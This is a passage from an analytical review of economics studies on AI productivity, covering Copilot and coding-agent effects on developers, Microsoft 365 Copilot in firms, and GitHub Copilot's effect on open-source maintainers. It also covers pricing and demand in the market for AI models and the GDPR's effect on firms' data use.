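The freelancers' 55.8% reduction in time is equivalent to a 126% rise in output, compared with 26% here. The whole difference could be because coding is only part of a developer's job. Suppose a developer spends a share $s$ of her time on coding that Copilot speeds up as much as it did the freelancers' task, and the rest on meetings, design and review that it doesn't speed up. Each piece of work then takes $1 - 0.558s$ of the time it used to. Output rises by 26% if this equals $1/1.26$, or about 0.79, which makes $s$ about 37%. That share is plausible, but the trials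 did not measure it.

### Coding agents and finished software

Coding agents can write whole features, run tests and submit pull requests, so they could have a much larger effect than the Copilot of 2022. Peng's co-authors Demirer and Musolff, with Yang, compared the two kinds of tool in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). The study had no random assignment, so they paired each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one who had submitted a pull request on the same date a year earlier. Using the earlier year reduces the risk that the comparison group was also using AI. They then measured how much more the adopters' output had grown 21 to 30 weeks later.

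| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Agents that work on their own added further pull requests equal to 72% of a developer's earlier number.

The 11% for autocomplete falls within the wide range from the field experiments, though well below the central estimate. For commits, Demirer and colleagues found a larger increase than the trials did, 36% compared with 13.55%. The two studies also calculate percentages differently. Demirer and colleagues average each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. Agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the busiest. Cui and colleagues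 divide the average gain by average output, which is closer to the change a company would see in its total output.

People may also adopt tools just as they are getting busy, which would inflate the estimates. To gauge this bias, the researchers applied their method to Docker, a software-packaging tool without AI, and found 23% more commits. Docker may itself increase commits, so 23% is an upper limit on the bias. That is small compared with the effect of agents, but not compared with the 36% effect of autocomplete.

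Demirer and colleagues explain the decline from lines of code to releases with a model in which every stage needs human work as well as material from the stage before. If that material grows by a factor $A$ while human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor

$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

where $\theta$ measures how much the stage relies on that material and $\sigma$ how easily the material can replace human effort. The autocomplete data fit best with $\theta = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, so $\rho = -3$. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, which gives $G = 1.54$ for files, close to the measured 1.51. Even with unlimited code, $G$ could not exceed 1.59. Agents break through that ceiling, presumably because they do some of the later work themselves. The authors call the model highly stylised,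 and it is better read as an illustration of the bottleneck than as a forecast.

Extra software is also useful only if people use it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise.

Chen and Stratton studied work inside companies, which public GitHub data don't include. The August 2026 version of their paper uses 300 million records from Jellyfish, a firm that tracks engineering teams' activity, to compare companies that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. Assistants such as the early Copilot raised pull requests by 5%, which was not statistically significant, while agents raised them by 23%. These estimates cover everyone at a company, whether or not they used the tools, so the comparable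 figure from Peng's trials is the intention-to-treat effect of 4.66%, which is close to the 5% for assistants.

Finished work rose much less. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks that teams closed once the code was in use, and found no significant increase after companies adopted agents. Their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. They also found no sign that tasks had become larger, which would have hidden an increase. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that a November update extends the data to August 2026 and covers 655 companies.

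Agents therefore seem to raise the number of pull requests more than autocomplete did, but pull requests have become a weaker measure of output. In Peng's trials, a person wrote or accepted every line before submitting it, and the approval rate at Microsoft rose. More submissions need revision when agents are used, so a 26% rise in pull requests today would probably mean a smaller rise in finished software than it did in 2023.

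## Studies of office work, open-source projects and the market for AI models

Peng's studies of office work, open-source software and the market for AI models rely at least partly on records that only Microsoft or GitHub holds.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot in 56 companies

When Microsoft 365 Copilot first went on sale, each company could buy only a small number of licences. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used this shortage to run an experiment, reported in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*. All four authors, including Peng, worked at Microsoft. They persuaded 56 very large firms to assign some licences by lottery among more than 6,000 workers and to keep those assignments for six months.

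Microsoft's software logs when someone opens an email, joins a meeting or edits a document, but the researchers could not see the contents. They compared changes in licence holders' habits with changes in the control group's habits at the same firm over the same months. In an average week only 38% of licence holders used Copilot, and the rate ranged from 9% at one firm to 75% at another. The researchers therefore estimated both the effect of receiving a licence and the effect on people who used the tool, as in the coding trials.

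| Outcome | Control average | Effect of a licence | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reading email, per week | 170 minutes | −12 minutes (7%) | −31 minutes (18%) |
| Time to reply after opening an email | 476 minutes | −18 minutes (4%) | −46 minutes (10%) |
| Time to complete a Word document | 7.5 days | −0.48 days (6%) | −0.93 days (12%) |
| Time in Teams meetings, per week | 249 minutes | +2 minutes (not significant) | +6 minutes (not significant) |

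The main results in the abstract are that users spent half an hour less on email and completed documents 12% faster. Averaged over everyone with a licence, including those who didn't use it, the gains were about half as large or less.

Some of the fall in the average time to complete a document may come from extra, quickly finished documents, because licence holders completed slightly more documents within a week and no fewer slow ones. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since the extra documents would have lowered the average by only about 0.2 days even if they had taken no time.

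People used Copilot most in Teams, often to summarise meetings, but average meeting time hardly changed. It rose significantly at six of the 56 firms and fell significantly at about as many, compared with the total of about three significant changes expected by chance. Dillon and colleagues suggest that some teams used the summaries to shorten meetings, while others moved more work into meetings because Copilot could write it up.

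The study's main weakness is that it measures activity and not output. The logs can show that someone spent half an hour less on email, but not whether they did something more valuable with the time or missed something important in a summary.

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) later analyzed the same experiment in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* and reported effects of a different size. Peng is not an author, but they thank him for help with the experiment. They found that, across 66 firms and 7,137 workers, access to Copilot cut email time by 1.3 hours a week. Workers who used it in at least half the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31%.

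Much of the increase from 12 minutes to 1.3 hours is due to a different definition of email time. The first paper counted the minutes that a worker had an email open. The second counted whole sessions, which include time spent writing replies and any gap of less than 15 minutes between messages. Ten minutes spent on a spreadsheet between two emails therefore counts as email time. Because Copilot users open fewer emails, some of their sessions split and the gaps are no longer counted, so the measured saving could be larger than the real one.

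The effect on documents became less certain. Among regular Word users, those who often used Copilot completed documents 5% faster on average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 20% faster to 10% slower, which includes both the original 12% and no effect. Only documents with several contributors showed a significant improvement.

Peng had already co-written studies of Microsoft's assistants in more controlled settings, including *Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity*, with Benjamin Edelman and Donald Ngwe, and the trial of the company's security assistant. Dillon and colleagues class both as laboratory studies, in which participants do assigned tasks that usually suit the tool. Researchers can measure the quality of the work in such studies, but not from the office logs.

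### GitHub Copilot and open-source maintainers

The maintainers who run open-source projects write code, but they also answer bug reports and review strangers' contributions. Many would rather spend more time on the code. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) examines whether GitHub Copilot changes how maintainers divide their time. Peng wrote the paper with three researchers at Harvard Business School and Kevin Xu of GitHub, which also gave the project financial support.

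GitHub began charging $10 a month for Copilot in June 2022 but kept it free for maintainers of the most popular projects. It ranked projects by a secret formula and chose a cut-off. Maintainers who just qualified should closely resemble those who just missed out, so a sudden difference in behaviour at the cut-off is probably due to free access. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. The researchers estimated

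$$y_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E_{it} + \beta_2 R_{it} + \beta_3 E_{it} R_{it} + \epsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the outcome for developer $i$ in week $t$, $R_{it}$ is the rank of the developer's best project, measured from the cut-off, and $E_{it}$ is 1 for those who qualify. The equation fits a separate straight line on each side, and $\beta_1$ is the jump between them. The full dataset covers 187,489 developers, but the main estimates use only those within 100 places of the cut-off, about 5,500 people. Developers on the two sides had similar numbers of followers and similarly old accounts, which supports the comparison.

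In the first year, free access raised coding's share of a maintainer's activity by 5.4 percentage points, from 43.4%, and lowered project management's share by 10 points, from 40.2%. These are shares of logged actions, not hours, so uploading a day's work counts the same as labeling a bug report. Coding gained only about half of the share that project management lost. Most of the rest went to "starring", which is roughly like bookmarking a project. Coding rose by 11.2 points among developers with newer accounts and by 2.5 points among the others.

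The estimated effects are too large for the number of people who used Copilot. Free access raised the share of developers who tried it that year from 10% to about 16%, yet Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that free access reduced the average number of people a developer worked with by 79%. If the 16% had typical numbers of collaborators and stopped working with anyone, the average would have fallen by only 16%. A 10-point fall in project management's share of activity would require users to cut that share by 62 points, but the typical share was only 40%. The records omit Copilot use through company licences, but there is no obvious reason why free personal access would have increased that use. Something other than Copilot probably explains much of the estimated effects.

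The paper's own alternative estimates point the same way.

| Comparison | Coding | Project management |
|---|---|---|
| Developers within 100 places of the cut-off | +5.4 points | −10.0 points |
| Developers within 35 to 38 places | +2.3 points | −5.1 points |
| Change from the year before to the year after, across the cut-off | +3.2 points | −3.3 points |
| Same change, students with free access against non-students | +1.0 points | −1.3 points |

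Hoffmann and colleagues treat these results as confirmation because every estimate has the same sign. But the effect on project management shrinks by two-thirds in the third comparison, which removes any gap that existed before Copilot went on sale. The reported standard errors, about 0.2 points in the main analysis, are probably several times too small. They seem to be calculated as if dozens of weekly records from one developer were independent, although each record is a running total that changes little from week to week.

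The study also covers only public projects. About 45.5% of Copilot use fell in weeks when the developer had no public activity, so much of the work that Copilot affected is missing. The researchers suggest doubling their estimates to allow for this, on the assumption that private work changed in the same way, but they cannot test that assumption with their data. A modest shift towards coding is plausible, but the 10-point fall in project management is not a reliable measure of Copilot's effect.

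### The market for AI models

Businesses that build AI into their products usually rent a model over the internet and pay by the token, a short piece of text, often only part of a word. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), with Peng as fourth author, studied who sells these tokens, at what price and to whom. Most of the data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models and publishes their prices and usage. The researchers added records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service of how much each business customer used each model from July 2023 to June 2025.

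During 2025, the number of models that had appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651. Over about two years, the price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, fell by a factor of 1,000, but the average price customers paid stayed fairly steady because they kept moving to better models. In the Azure records, just over half of firms used a single model in a given month, down from more than three-quarters in mid-2023. Most firms that used several models still relied on one for nearly all their use.

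Any company with enough computing power can download an open-source model and sell access to it, so sellers of the same model compete on price. To compare prices at equal quality, the researchers used an index that combines scores from eight benchmarks. In a regression on 152 models, being open-source lowers the logarithm of the price by 2.00, which implies a price cut of

$$1 - e^{-2.00} = 86.5\%$$

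The abstract rounds the 86.5% cut to 90%, which changes the price ratio considerably. A closed model costs 7.4 times as much with an 86.5% cut, but would cost ten times as much with a 90% cut. Other versions of the paper's regression give cuts of 85% to 91%.

Closed models still had about 75% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, even though open-source models with equal benchmark scores cost about an eighth as much. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index misses some abilities, or that buyers pay for reputation, privacy and customer support. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Many are start-ups, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. The 90% price gap, measured at equal benchmark scores on one marketplace, may therefore overstate what a typical company would save by switching.

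The paper also estimates the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. The preferred estimate is 1.11. If a seller halves its price, the number of tokens it sells rises by a factor of $2^{1.11}$, or about 2.16. Its customers' spending changes by

$$\frac{\text{new spending}}{\text{old spending}} = \frac{1}{2} \times 2^{1.11} \approx 1.08$$

A customer group that spent $100 would now spend about $108. With an elasticity of 1, spending would stay at $100. The standard error of 0.22 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.68 to 1.54, so the group could spend from $80 to $145.

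This calculation applies to one seller of an open-source model whose rivals keep their prices unchanged, so part of the extra business comes from those rivals. If every seller halved its price, none would gain customers from the others, and total purchases would rise by less. With a market-wide elasticity of 0.5, for instance, total spending would fall from $100 to about $71.

The researchers apply this reasoning to the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use increases its total consumption. If a model needs half as much computing per token, total computing rises only if customers buy more than twice as many tokens. The elasticity for a single seller is barely above one, and the market's must be lower, so they conclude that the paradox is unlikely in the short run. They leave open what happens over several years, as firms find new uses for AI.

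The weak point is the estimate for a single seller. When several companies sell an identical model, customers should readily switch to the cheapest, which would make the elasticity much higher than 1.11. Sellers may raise prices when demand is strong, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully remove this problem. OpenRouter's automatic routing, however, raises the estimate because it favours cheap sellers. If the true figure for one seller were 3 or 4, it would no longer follow that the market's elasticity is below 1.

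*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a related article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. Peng is not among the authors, and the article uses only OpenRouter data. Its abstract repeats the thousandfold fall in prices and the 90% gap but does not mention elasticities.

### Privacy law and access to company data

Peng and Demirer have also used cloud-computing records to study the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the comparison group. The researchers estimate that the law raised the cost of data by 22% but total production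 costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small part of firms' costs. The study excludes multinationals and does not try to value the benefits of privacy.

Studies like these would be very difficult without a company's cooperation. Ordinary business statistics do not record how much data a firm stores or how long its staff spend reading email. Microsoft could also arrange a lottery across dozens of firms because it controlled the supply of licences. GitHub knew who qualified for free Copilot and on which days they used it.

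The same arrangement limits what outsiders can check. Anyone can download maintainers' public activity from GitHub, but the company has not published its ranking formula or the cut-off. An independent team therefore cannot tell who qualified or test whether the gap in project management existed before June 2022. Outsiders also cannot access the office logs or the Azure records. The privacy paper does not name the cloud provider, which makes it hard to judge how typical the provider's customers are. The OpenRouter results are easier to check because the prices and usage figures come from public web pages, and the elasticity estimate uses no Azure data.

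Some of this secrecy protects workers and customers, and publishing the raw records would be a poor solution. Statistical agencies face the same problem with tax data and often let approved researchers analyse it on secure computers. GitHub could offer similar access to the maintainers' ranks.
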